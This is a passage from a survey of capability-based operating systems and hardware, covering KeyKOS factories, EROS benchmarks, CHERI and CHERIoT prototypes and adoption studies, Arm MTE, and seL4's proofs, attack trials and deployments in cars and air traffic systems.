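KeyKOS could also attenuate access to whole structures. Ordinary read-only access to a node still let a program take out a more powerful key and use it to change something further down. A sense key weakened every key fetched through it, so its holder could explore a whole tree of nodes and pages without being able to change any of it.

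### The factory and the checkpoint

Suppose that one company has a secret algorithm and another has secret data. The second company wants to run the algorithm on its data, but neither wants the other to obtain a copy. Hydra's confinement left a procedure with no private storage that survived the call. KeyKOS used a factory, a trusted object that created domains with a particular program already installed. It worked as follows:

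1. The algorithm's owner built a factory, installed the program and any keys the program needed, and gave the data's owner a key to the factory. This key did not allow anyone to read the program.
2. The data's owner passed the key to a factory of their own, which checked the keys that the new domain would hold. Sense keys and certain other harmless keys were acceptable. Any other key to something outside was a "hole" through which data might escape.
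3. If the factory had no holes, or only holes the data's owner accepted, the data's owner asked it for a new domain. The storage came from the data owner's own allocation.
4. The program processed the data. It had no key through which to send the data back to the algorithm's owner.

The check did not require analyzing the program's code, because even a malicious program could communicate only through its keys. But the check did not close timing channels. A domain could time how long a shared page took to load and infer whether another domain had used it recently. Rajunas and colleagues expected other activity on the machine to obscure such signals but reported no measurements.

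Every five minutes the kernel saved a checkpoint of the whole system. All the state outside the kernel was in pages and nodes, so the kernel only had to record which ones had changed and write them to a reserved area of the disk. After a crash, every domain continued from the last checkpoint. Programs needed no code to save or reload their state, and keys never had to leave the system, as CAL-TSS's capabilities would have done. But a crash could undo up to five minutes of work. The developers had written a journaling facility for applications that could not accept this loss, but no commercial customer was using it in 1986.

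There is little evidence of production use. Rajunas and colleagues say that KeyKOS had supported commercial applications since 1983 and that keeping duplicate copies of data on separate disks had been very useful for those applications. Their statement establishes at least three years of paid use, but they name no customers and give no number of machines, so the scale is unknown.

### The EROS experiments of 1999

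Jonathan Shapiro redesigned KeyKOS as EROS for inexpensive PC processors. Many people expected both capabilities and automatic checkpoints to make a system slow, and Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) set out to test this in *EROS*. The kernel kept pages and nodes as KeyKOS did, but it translated the capabilities for a program's memory into the processor's existing page tables, so the processor could check ordinary memory accesses at full speed. The kernel also kept active processes in a table for quick access and copied their state back to nodes when necessary.

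Shapiro and colleagues compared EROS with Linux 2.2.5 on a 400 MHz Pentium II with 192 megabytes of memory. The results below come from the slides for their conference talk.

| Operation | Linux | EROS |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest system call | 0.7 µs | 1.6 µs |
| Handling a page fault | 67 µs | 3.67 µs |
| Enlarging a program's memory | 31.7 µs | 20.4 µs |
| Switching between processes | 1.26 µs | 1.19 µs |
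| Creating a process | 1.92 ms | 0.66 ms |
| Sending a gigabyte through a pipe | 3.85 s | 3.56 s |
| Delay in sending through a pipe | 8.34 µs | 5.66 µs |

EROS was slower only on the simplest system call, probably because even that call invoked a capability. The page-fault figure for Linux comes from the older 2.0.34 kernel because a bug had temporarily slowed page faults in the 2.2 series. The pipe results are the most relevant to capabilities. A pipe carries data from one program to another, and EROS provided pipes through a service outside the kernel. EROS therefore crossed more protection boundaries than Linux, but it was still slightly faster.

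The team also compared EROS with L4, a small kernel designed mainly for fast messages. A message took 640 processor cycles on EROS and 454 on L4. EROS did more work for each message because it saved all the registers, to avoid leaking information through them, and identified the recipient by a capability, whereas L4 used a thread number.

These experiments refute the claim that a capability kernel on standard hardware must be slow at basic operations. They are much weaker evidence about complete systems. In June 1999 Shapiro described EROS as quite fast but with "minimal applications", and the team did not yet have a working TCP/IP stack, the software needed for internet connections, so nobody could measure a web server or a busy database on it. A full set of device drivers might have revealed other slowdowns, and the microbenchmarks do not show how checkpoints affected a heavily loaded machine.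 The EROS team had also chosen the seven operations itself. Its published conclusion, that dividing software into protected parts "may be less costly than commonly believed", is suitably cautious.

### CapROS and Coyotos

EROS had two direct successors. CapROS continued from the EROS source code, and Charlie Landau, one of the KeyKOS developers, coordinated the open-source work. Coyotos was a new design on the same principles. Neither is known to have led to a commercial product. IBM Research also started the Cougar project, which was meant to combine ideas from EROS and L4 in software for small devices and their servers. The ideas survived better than the systems, notably in the seL4 microkernel and the programming language E.

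### The Flask objection

Some organizations need rules that individual users cannot override. A military system, for instance, must prevent a cleared user from giving secret files to somebody without clearance. In the *Capability-Based Systems* section of their paper on the Flask security architecture, Smalley and colleagues (1999) argue that capabilities are poorly suited to this because the holder of a capability controls its direct transfer to others. Hydra and KeyKOS have special mechanisms to limit the spread of capabilities, but Smalley and colleagues consider these complicated and useful mainly for the policies their designers had in mind. They still see a role for capabilities in enforcing least privilege. In Flask's own prototype, a central policy decides whether capabilities are valid.

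Rajunas and colleagues had answered much of this objection 13 years earlier. A key can travel only between domains that can already communicate. If an administrator sets up two groups with no keys between them, the groups stay separate however freely their members copy keys. For limited sharing, the administrator can provide a hole in this separation that leads to a trusted program, which enforces the policy. Rajunas and colleagues rejected attaching a security label to every key and checking it on each use, which they expected to slow the system and confuse the design.

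EROS put a reference monitor between compartments. The monitor controls the transfer of capabilities and can insert forwarding objects to allow revocation, according to lecture notes from the University of New South Wales' *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002). Shapiro's *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004) adds that a definite procedure exists for deciding whether such a system can enforce a given policy. By then, researchers had verified the confinement mechanism but not the code that implemented it.

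The KeyKOS reply shows that capabilities and central policies are compatible, but the complaint about complexity is still a serious one. KeyKOS had 25,000 lines of trusted code outside the kernel, as many as in the kernel. It had only a prototype of the database that would have let an administrator look up who could reach what. Rajunas and colleagues also concede that if two domains can exchange keys, the administrator generally cannot be sure of separating them later. An administrator therefore has to foresee many restrictions when setting up the system, whereas a system that checks every use can apply a new rule to capabilities that programs already hold.

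### Why no widely used product followed

CAL-TSS was not good enough to put into service, so its funding ran out and the project ended. Hydra had years of support from the US Defense Department but attracted few users. More money would have helped mainly by paying for the missing software.

Saving the whole system automatically may account for some of the difficulty. In *DMA vs. Persistence*, Shapiro (2005) acknowledges that such a system has to handle the disk differently from every other device. A checkpoint can also preserve damage, so the EROS kernel ran consistency checks before saving one. However, Shapiro (1999) argued that automatic saving was faster and less intrusive for applications in all but one special case. CAL-TSS shows that leaving it out also causes trouble, since capabilities must survive a restart somehow. The System/38 sold well with a single-level store, so customers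 did not object to permanent objects in principle. Whole-system persistence probably added to the work of building these kernels, but it is unlikely to have decided whether they succeeded.

A lack of software is the best-supported explanation. The builders of CAL-TSS and Hydra blamed it for their systems' difficulties, and EROS lacked applications when its benchmarks drew attention. Compatibility problems made the shortage worse. In June 1999 the Linux developer Theodore Ts'o, in *Re: Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture*, argued that capabilities ruin any hope of compatibility with POSIX, because `open()` and many other calls would need an extra argument to specify the capability.

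Ts'o overstated the problem, since a capability system can imitate an older one. The CAL-TSS team wrote a simulator for Control Data's Scope system in about three months of one person's work, and many existing programs ran on it unchanged. KeyKOS supported IBM's CMS, and its developers did most of their own programming there. But programs written for the older system do not use capabilities, so a customer who runs only those programs gains little from changing kernels. KeyKOS had this compatibility and paying users, and it still did not spread. Its dependence on mainframes may also have held it back, because Key Logic had written the kernel in assembly language and would have had to rewrite it for any other type of processor.

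## Prototype trials and adoption surveys: CHERI processors

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) extends ordinary processor designs so that when programmers recompile an existing C or C++ program for it, the program's pointers become capabilities. Hydra and EROS, by contrast, needed new software that few people wrote. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, some of whom also worked on Capsicum, have been developing CHERI since about 2010. Arm built it into an experimental processor, Morello. Microsoft began CHERIoT, a version for microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and industrial equipment. Almost all the measurements so far come from prototypes.

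### A buffer overflow on a CHERI processor

On a conventional 64-bit processor, a pointer is simply an address. A CHERI pointer takes up 128 bits plus one hidden bit. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, list its parts:

- The address is the same 64-bit number as before.
- The bounds mark the start and end of the memory that the pointer may reach.
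- The permissions determine whether a program may use the pointer to read, write or execute.
- The object type is for sealing, which locks a pointer against use.
- The validity tag is the hidden bit. On Morello it is in memory that programs cannot access, as *CAPIO* (2025) notes.

Two uncompressed bounds would need another 128 bits, so CHERI compresses them. Because the compressed form cannot represent every pair of bounds exactly, memory allocators have to leave padding around some objects.

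Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for a user's name and somebody types 20 characters. In the notation of Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, the pointer to this buffer could be `0x40c19000 [rwRW,0x40c19000-0x40c19010]`. The small letters permit reading and writing ordinary data, and the capitals permit reading and writing capabilities. The overflow then goes as follows:

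1. The memory allocator returns the pointer with its bounds narrowed to the 16 bytes.
2. The program copies the characters one by one. At each write the processor checks the tag, the permissions and the bounds. The first 16 characters pass and fill the buffer up to `0x40c1900f`.
3. The 17th character would go to `0x40c19010`, the first address beyond the buffer. The processor raises an exception instead of writing, and the operating system normally stops the program.

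On a conventional processor, the last four characters would have overwritten whatever came next in memory. If that was the address of code the program was about to run, an attacker could have taken control. CHERI also protects the pointers themselves. Writing ordinary data over a pointer clears its tag, as on the System/38, and a program can narrow a pointer's bounds but never widen them. Unlike the iAPX 432, CHERI needs no table in memory for the check on bounds.

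Bounds do not prevent a program from using memory it has already freed. To prevent this, CheriBSD, a CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, does not reuse freed memory until it has found and invalidated old capabilities to it. This method revokes capabilities without an intermediary, but searching for them adds overhead. Morello Linux does not yet support it.

### Sealing and compartments

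Nobody can use or change a sealed capability until a program with the matching key unseals it. A related kind, the sealed entry or "sentry", lets its holder call a piece of code only at one fixed address. Programmers can use both kinds to divide a single program into compartments that call one another only through fixed entries. Conventional sandboxes usually put untrusted code in a separate process and share memory in whole pages. A CHERI compartment can instead share an exact range of bytes by passing a capability for it.

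Compartments are less mature than overflow protection. Guzairov and colleagues found that malicious code could escape its compartment on both CheriBSD and Morello Linux. They assumed that the hardware was sound and traced the problem to how the two operating systems handle capabilities. They did not test direct system calls, which matter for least privilege because CHERI's capabilities control memory, while programs on these systems still get files and network connections through the operating system. Unless system calls are also restricted, a compartment could keep much of the program's ambient authority.

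### Porting a desktop and six databases

CHERI's researchers had adapted operating-system software by 2019. In 2021, before Morello boards were available, Capabilities Limited, a company that some of them had founded, spent three staff-months adapting part of an open-source desktop, including the X11 window system, the Qt libraries and parts of KDE. *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that the team changed roughly 1,600 of about 6 million lines, or 0.026%. The team had no CHERI hardware on which to measure speed, and it could check only what the test suites and its own use of the applications covered.

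The team then examined five years of security advisories and patches for some of this software and judged that CHERI would have substantially mitigated 73.8% of them. Memory errors accounted for 90% of the vulnerabilities in X11 and all of those in supporting libraries such as the image library giflib. For higher-level software, the estimate depended more on compartments, which would have helped with 82% of Qt's security notices and 43% of KDE's. That part of the estimate is weaker because the team had designed these compartments only on a whiteboard. Compartments also matter for memory errors, because an attack that would have taken over a program often crashes it instead on a CHERI processor, and only a compartment would keep the rest of the program running. Microsoft's security staff had separately estimated that CHERI would have stopped at least 67% of the company's critical memory-safety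 vulnerabilities from 2019.

Meignan--Masson and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, tried to port six databases to Morello. The Redis, LevelDB, SQLite and LadyBugDB ports worked. The team added between 12 and 140 lines to each of these four, or about 0.01% to 0.05% of the code, which agrees well with the desktop trial. Problems typically came from code that stored a pointer in a 64-bit integer, which loses the bounds and the tag, or that assumed every pointer was 8 bytes long.

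The other two ports failed. The team could not port MySQL, a program of 4 million lines, because it depends on the encryption library OpenSSL and they had no version of that library that used capabilities as pointers. DuckDB could run only simple queries, even after the team had fixed several kinds of problem. Because one missing library can stop a port, the share of changed lines is a poor guide to difficulty.

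### Speed on Morello

Arm had 12 months to develop Morello, so its engineers extended an existing processor, the Neoverse N1. The chip has four cores and runs at 2.5 GHz. According to the University of Cambridge, it was part of a £187 million programme supported by the UK government, including more than £50 million committed by Arm.

Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023) report in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* that CHERI increased the area of the processor cores and their caches by less than 6%. By then more than 70 organizations had together adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code. Watson and colleagues also timed programs from SPECint 2006, an industry-standard benchmark suite. They include designers of CHERI and employees of Arm, so they had a stake in the result. They used FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, so they could alter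 Morello's design and measure it again. The first figure below comes from the project's own results page, CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results*.

| Configuration | Average overhead |
|---|---|
| Morello as shipped, with all pointers as capabilities | 28.01% |
| Same hardware, with code that avoids a branch prediction problem | 14.97% |
| Also with a faster check when storing capabilities | 7.40% |
| Also with larger store queues | 5.70% |
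| Model of a future optimized processor | 1.8–3.0% |

Morello's branch predictor, which guesses what code will run next, does not predict changes in the bounds of the running code, so the processor stalls on calls between libraries. The code behind the second figure avoids these stalls by giving the whole program one set of bounds. This relaxes part of the protection, so the 14.97% is not the overhead of full protection on the shipped chip. The next two improvements are changes to the hardware. Watson and colleagues think newer Arm designs already behave as the first requires. The second concerns the store queues, which hold writes on their way to memory and had been sized for ordinary pointers.

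For the last figure, the team compiled programs with double-width pointers but ordinary instructions, reasoning that pointer width is the main source of overhead that better engineering cannot remove. That may be right, but the figure is an estimate for a processor that nobody has built.

Averages also hide large differences between programs. In *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, Sun, Singer and Wang (2025) ran 20 programs on a Morello board with full protection. The JavaScript engine QuickJS took 166% longer than without capabilities, and SQLite took 61% longer. LLaMA.cpp, which runs language models and seldom loads or stores a pointer, took only 1.3% longer to generate text, and one benchmark ran about 8% faster. Wider pointers take up more of the processor's caches, so programs that follow many pointers generally slow down most.

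The measured slowdown depends on the test as well as the program. Meignan--Masson and colleagues also timed SQLite on Morello and found no measurable slowdown. Sun and colleagues used SQLite's own speed test, whereas Meignan--Masson and colleagues ran business transactions through a Python program, where work outside the database probably hid most of the overhead.

Evidence from newer designs is still scarce. *CHERI performance* (Shaw, 2026) presented results for a 64-bit processor from Shaw's employer, Codasip, which also came from an FPGA. In November 2026, Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026) wrote in *TechReport* that CHERI's performance impact "remains understudied", because researchers had lacked a simulator detailed enough to compare designs, which the team has now released.

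### Chip area and code changes for CHERIoT

Microcontrollers usually have simple processors that lack the virtual memory found in phones and servers. Many use a simpler mechanism that sets access permissions for a small number of memory regions. On RISC-V, an instruction set that any company may implement, this mechanism is PMP (physical memory protection).

van der Maas (2025), in *Sonata*, compares the two on Ibex, a small RISC-V core. The plain core occupies the area of 57,000 simple logic gates. It grows to 81,000 with PMP and 90,000 with CHERIoT. CHERIoT thus makes the plain core 57% larger, but a manufacturer that would have included PMP anyway needs only 11% more. The core is also a small part of a chip. Over the whole chip, the cost is 0.6% for PMP and 1% for CHERIoT. These figures come from lowRISC, which develops the Sonata board for CHERIoT, and they cover area only, not speed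 or power.

The same slides give the code changes for a network stack, the software that connects a device to the internet. The developers combined four existing packages, totalling 147,000 lines, without changing them and wrote a wrapper of 6,000 lines, or 4%. This is over 100 times the share in the desktop trial, but the work was probably different. *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) describes a compatibility layer in CHERIoT's operating system for running such components in compartments. If the wrapper does this job, the 4% includes some of the work of least privilege, which the desktop team planned but never implemented.

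### Memory tagging, a cheaper rival

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) addresses many of the same bugs. It divides memory into blocks of 16 bytes and gives each block one of 16 tags. Each pointer also has a tag, stored in four of its upper bits, and the processor compares the pointer's tag with the block's on each access. In the example of the 20-character name, the 17th character falls in the next block. The processor stops the program if that block has a different tag, but by chance it may have the same one. If the buffer were 10 bytes long, the next 6 bytes would be in the same block, and MTE would not detect an overflow into them.

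Meignan--Masson and colleagues ran small, deliberately buggy programs 200 times each. MTE detected 89% of accesses outside an object's bounds and 88% of uses of freed memory. CHERI detected every out-of-bounds access, but it can't catch uses of freed memory without the search for old capabilities. MTE also left variables on the stack unprotected, because only Android's tools fully support tagging there.

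The team also compared MTE and CHERI on the databases. It ran MTE on a commercial Ampere server and CHERI on Morello, and compared each with unprotected code on the same machine.

| Database | MTE: lines added | MTE: overhead | CHERI: lines added | CHERI: overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 61 | 1% | 140 | 5% |
| LevelDB | 13 | 7% | 12 | 53% |
| SQLite | 15 | Not measurable | 35 | Not measurable |
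| LadyBugDB | 63 | 9–14% | 55 | Negligible |
| MySQL | 56 | Up to 6% | Port failed | – |
| DuckDB | 225 | Up to 5% on average | Simple queries only | – |

Meignan--Masson and colleagues summarize CHERI's overhead as 20–60%, but among the complete databases only LevelDB falls in that range. CHERI also increased memory use by up to 66% in databases with many pointers. The comparison is between a research prototype and a finished product, so it probably overstates how much slower CHERI has to be. The comparison is better evidence about compatibility. All six databases ran with MTE, mostly after changes to how they allocate memory, and MTE does not require every library to be recompiled.

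MTE is not a capability system, however. A program can read a block's tag and put it into a pointer, as the Munich team did in one data structure. A correct tag therefore gives no authority, and tags alone cannot confine malicious code to a compartment. MTE may still be the better choice for a manufacturer that mainly wants to catch accidental memory errors in existing software. It is already in commercial processors, and its use in mobile devices is growing.

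### Chips and standards

Anderson and three other developers proposed adding CHERI to the main version of the LLVM compiler, but their plan excluded Morello. *Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, by Anderson, Clarke and colleagues, describes Morello as a prototype produced in limited numbers. CHERIoT is closer to the market. Its project released version 1.0 of the specification in November 2025, after almost a year without changes to the instruction set.

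SCI Semiconductor, a British company, received its first ICENI chips in March 2026. The CHERIoT project's announcement calls them the first CHERIoT silicon. They run at up to 250 MHz, below the 300 MHz target in the company's roadmap. A co-founder of SCI wrote the announcement and discloses that role in it.

SCI had expected to ship in volume in early 2026. That September it raised £5 million to increase production and had more than £2 million in orders, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). In November a promotional article in the trade press, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026), still described the company as developing ICENI. Neither article shows that customers have received chips in volume. The most reliable count of CHERIoT hardware in users' hands is the 125 Sonata development boards that went to companies and universities.

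The RISC-V standard for CHERI is also late. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled a frozen specification for June 2025 and technical approval for that August, but the proposal was still in architecture review in November. In January 2026, *Introduce RVY extension feature* (Richardson, 2026), an LLVM change then under review, labelled the proposal experimental, at version 0.96. This has not delayed ICENI, which uses CHERIoT's own instructions. But the CHERIoT project plans to build its version 2.0 on the standard, and without a common standard each company has to maintain more of its own tools.

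### Two studies of adoption

*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examined the market using interviews, a survey and business data. It counted 136 companies and an estimated 875 people with experience of CHERI, most of them in the UK. Government programmes had created most of this awareness. The department had a stake in the subject because it wanted to encourage adoption of a technology the government had funded.

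According to DSIT, chip makers won't produce hardware that has no software, programmers won't write software for hardware that doesn't exist, and most customers are unaware of the risks and don't ask for either. Morello gave programmers hardware to work on, but it was never for sale as a product. The study describes many of the main barriers as economic rather than technical.

It predicted that embedded systems would adopt CHERI first, because their processors are simpler and cheaper and many products have little old software to update. Phones were unlikely to follow soon, because CHERI would compete for chip area with features that customers want more and phone makers would have to update a lot of software. SCI's choice of microcontrollers fits the forecast.

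Two years later, the CHERI Alliance, the industry's own association, found much the same obstacles. Its *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) places most adoption in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. Software had advanced faster than hardware, and most organizations still depended on FPGAs, prototype chips or development boards. The barriers included a shortage of production chips, fragmented tools, an unfinished standard and limited commercial demand. The assessment drew on public sources and conversations with people in the field (Finney, *Introducing the CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026*, 2026).

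The CHERI Alliance exists to promote CHERI, and its *SCI Semiconductor* page lists the chip company as a founder member, so the Alliance's optimism about future markets deserves some caution. Its admission that demand is limited is more credible because it goes against its members' interests. Production of ICENI could ease the shortage of silicon. Demand is less certain, since SCI's reported orders are worth about one-hundredth as much as the programme that paid for Morello.

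## Proof, attack trials and field use: the seL4 microkernel

seL4 is a capability-based microkernel for ordinary processors, so its users do not have to wait for new chips as CHERI's do. Researchers in Sydney developed it, and in July 2009 they finished a computer-checked mathematical proof that its C code matches its specification. No operating system kernel had had such a proof before. Since then, attackers have failed to take over seL4-based aircraft in two trials, and the Chinese car maker NIO has put the kernel into mass production. Much of the evidence comes from seL4's creators and from the seL4 Foundation, which promotes the kernel.

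### Kernel memory as a capability

Gernot Heiser, who leads the group that created seL4, puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system (*seL4*, Heiser 2026). File systems, network software and device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs.

Most kernels take the memory for their own records from a common pool. A program that starts enough threads can drain the pool and so disrupt every other program. seL4 has no such pool. When the system starts, the kernel sets aside memory for its fixed data and a small stack, then gives the first program capabilities for all the rest. This memory is "untyped", and nobody can use it until a program retypes it, which means turning part of it into a particular kind of object. To start a new program, an existing one (the parent) goes through these steps:

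1. The parent invokes the retype operation on a capability for untyped memory. The kernel creates the objects the new program needs, including a thread control block for the state of its thread, page tables, and frames. Frames are the only objects that hold a program's own code and data.
2. The kernel gives the parent a capability for each new object.
3. The parent inserts the frames into the page tables, which makes them appear at particular addresses in the new program's memory.
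4. The parent chooses which capabilities the new program will have, attenuating some of them if it wishes, and starts the thread.

If the new program later needs more kernel objects, it has to make them from untyped memory it holds, so it cannot use up memory belonging to another part of the system. The parent can also give the new program a large block of untyped memory to manage.

This approach gives application programmers more work. In the lecture *Microkernel Construction*, Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026) list more complicated programs and more fragmented memory among the approach's drawbacks. Programs even have to create each level of their page tables, a task other kernels do for them.

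One configuration of seL4 treats processor time in a similar way. It is meant for mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. A network driver might receive a budget of 2 microseconds in every 10, so it could respond quickly but never use more than a fifth of the processor.

### Capability spaces, endpoints and revocation

A seL4 program keeps its capabilities in objects called CNodes. Each CNode is an array of slots, and a slot can hold a capability for another CNode, so a program can build a tree of them. The program's capability space is everything it can reach from the root of this tree. KeyKOS and EROS used nodes in much the same way.

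A program refers to a capability by a number, which the kernel interprets a few digits at a time. Reusch and colleagues give the example 0x06100a. The first digit, 0, must match the first CNode's guard, a fixed value stored with the CNode. The next two digits, 61, select a slot containing a capability for a second CNode. The digits 00 match the second CNode's guard, and the last digit, a, selects the slot containing the requested capability.

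Programs communicate through endpoints, objects at which senders and receivers wait for each other. To send a message, a program needs a capability for the endpoint, and the message can carry capabilities. A server with many clients can give each client a capability for the same endpoint with a different number attached, called a badge. Clients cannot change or remove their badges, so the server can tell which client's capability was used to send each request.

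Revocation needs no intermediary because the kernel records which capabilities were derived from which, whether by copying, adding a badge or retyping. When a program revokes a capability, the kernel deletes every capability derived from it, whichever programs hold them. Revoking the capabilities for an object made from untyped memory also frees the memory for reuse. A long revocation could delay urgent work, so the kernel does it in small steps and handles interrupts between them.

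According to Heiser, seL4 is not prone to confused deputy attacks because it has no ambient authority. This is true of the kernel's own operations, but a server built on seL4 can still be vulnerable. If a file server accepts file names as text and opens the files with its own authority, a client can trick it much as the user tricked Tymshare's compiler.

### What the proofs establish

The main proof is of functional correctness. It connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation should do, a more detailed executable specification, and the C code. It shows that each more detailed version can do only what the version above it allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the verified C code therefore has no buffer overflows, null pointer errors or crashes.

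A specification can be wrong, however, so the researchers also proved that it enforces three security properties. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity means that a program running on the kernel cannot change data without authorization, availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn their information without authorization. A separate proof, available for some processors, shows that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

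The table combines information from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and news from Proofcraft (2026). Trustworthy Systems is the group that created seL4, and Proofcraft is the company that now does much of the proof work.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled program matches C code |
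|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Each entry applies to particular settings, and all assume the kernel runs on a single processor core. The mixed-criticality configuration has had a correctness proof since June 2026, but only on RISC-V. The 64-bit Arm proofs are the first security proofs to cover virtual machines, which many seL4 systems use to run Linux and other existing software.

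The proofs have often lagged behind the market. In 2021 the only Arm processors with a verified kernel were 32-bit models, although mobile devices had long ago moved to 64 bits. In *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021), microkerneldude complained that an unparalleled proof existed for an "obsolescent" architecture. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm took another five years.

Proofs also take a lot of work. The original correctness proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and needed 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C. Heiser estimates that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which is a strong reason to keep the kernel small. The effort required may be falling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties in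 the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### Assumptions and the flaws outside the proofs

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the system that the proofs assume are correct. They include about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines that run only when the kernel starts, and the hardware. The proofs also assume that no device overwrites the kernel. Many network cards and disks can write directly to memory, so a faulty driver could cause one to overwrite the kernel. Some computers have a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but the verified configurations do not cover it.

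The confidentiality guarantee also excludes timing channels and applies only between groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a timetable. Until 2026, developers had to build a single fixed timetable into the kernel. Proofcraft has since implemented and verified a way to change timetables while the system is running.

The security properties also depend on which programs receive which capabilities. If a developer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will let them use it. Developers can describe the intended distribution of capabilities in a dedicated language, and on 32-bit Arm a verified program sets up the system to match that description.

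The seL4 Foundation has recorded no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. It has found defects in every category of unverified code, including the parts that the proofs assume to be correct. The comparison is useful because the same project maintains both kinds of code. The Foundation has an interest in the result, but the code is public and anyone who found a counterexample could publish it.

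The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw of this kind. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance for memory that was no longer mapped. Verified configurations had the flaw too, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works. An attacker needed capabilities for mapping and unmapping page tables, which the two main seL4 development frameworks do not give to a system's components. But a component with untyped memory could create these capabilities itself.

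The same release fixed a worse flaw in an unverified configuration for x86 processors, which let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it together run code with the kernel's full privileges. Work on the mixed-criticality proofs had uncovered some of the other bugs fixed in that release. The next version followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting several of the issues. A buyer therefore has to check that the product uses a verified configuration and still has to install updates.

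### The helicopter and the drone

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for the first major attack trial through its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Engineers built seL4 into trucks, a land robot, a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* reports that a professional red team attacked the helicopter in flight at the final demonstration. The attackers started with full access to a non-critical camera feed and could crash the virtual machine that handled it, but they could not disrupt the mission.

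In 2021 DARPA took the programme's quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON and challenged the participants to "steal this drone". Nobody compromised it.

The helicopter trial is a better test of capabilities than the one at DEF CON because the red team began inside the virtual machine, as if the outer defences had already failed. The trial therefore tested whether the rest of the system could contain the attack. At DEF CON, attackers who failed to get past the outer defences would not have tested containment, though the convention did let many people with different skills try.

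Neither trial had a control, such as the same helicopter with the same virtual machines on an unverified kernel, so the results do not show how much the capabilities contributed, as opposed to the proofs or the engineers' decision to isolate the camera. The Foundation's account also omits how long the attackers had and which methods they tried. The Foundation is an interested party, and DARPA's former HACMS programme manager, John Launchbury, later joined its first board, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*.

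A failed attack proves little about undiscovered bugs. The cache flaw affected every earlier version of the kernel on the processors concerned, so it already existed during both trials, although the aircraft may have used configurations without it. The trials are good evidence that seL4 can contain an attacker in a carefully designed vehicle, but weak evidence about how a typical product would fare.

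### Cars, air traffic control and government

The largest known civilian deployment is in NIO's cars. NIO started the project in 2021 with two or three people, who built a prototype on seL4, and expanded the team to about 40 for the production version, SkyOS-M. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) dates mass production of the first model, the ONVO L60, to September 2024. At that time SkyOS-M handled vehicle body control, and NIO hoped to extend it to other parts of the car.

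The team had to write the services that seL4 leaves out, including process management, a file system and networking. It also implemented a subset of POSIX and built its own monitoring and logging tools. Ning Qu, who led the work, said the shortage of developers with microkernel experience was a continuing problem. Even if the team averaged only 20 people over two years, NIO would have put in about 40 person-years, well over three times the effort of the original correctness proof.

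Qu's slides also mention more than 600,000 vehicles, but that figure covers every version of SkyOS. Few of these vehicles can have contained seL4, because other versions, which do not use it, had been in NIO's cars since 2022, and the L60 had entered production only a month before the presentation. Heiser reports that NIO has since added seL4 to updated versions of several models, but he does not give a number.

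MEP, a supplier of communication systems, uses seL4 in SureVoice, a voice system that air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. MEP chose the kernel to keep the system available around the clock. SureVoice sells in far smaller numbers than a car, but its users depend on it heavily, so MEP's choice is a meaningful sign of trust in seL4.

Governments have been important customers and sponsors of seL4. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) started examining the kernel in 2016, and its researchers concluded that the proofs indicated a high level of resilience against software attacks. The NCSC joined the Foundation and, as Trustworthy Systems (2022) announced, began to fund research on seL4 while working with defence companies to deploy it. It also paid for the security proofs on 64-bit Arm. At the 2026 seL4 conference, its staff planned to describe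 several products and systems built on the kernel. Heiser says seL4 is also used in national security systems. The number of users is unknown, partly because many of these projects are secret.

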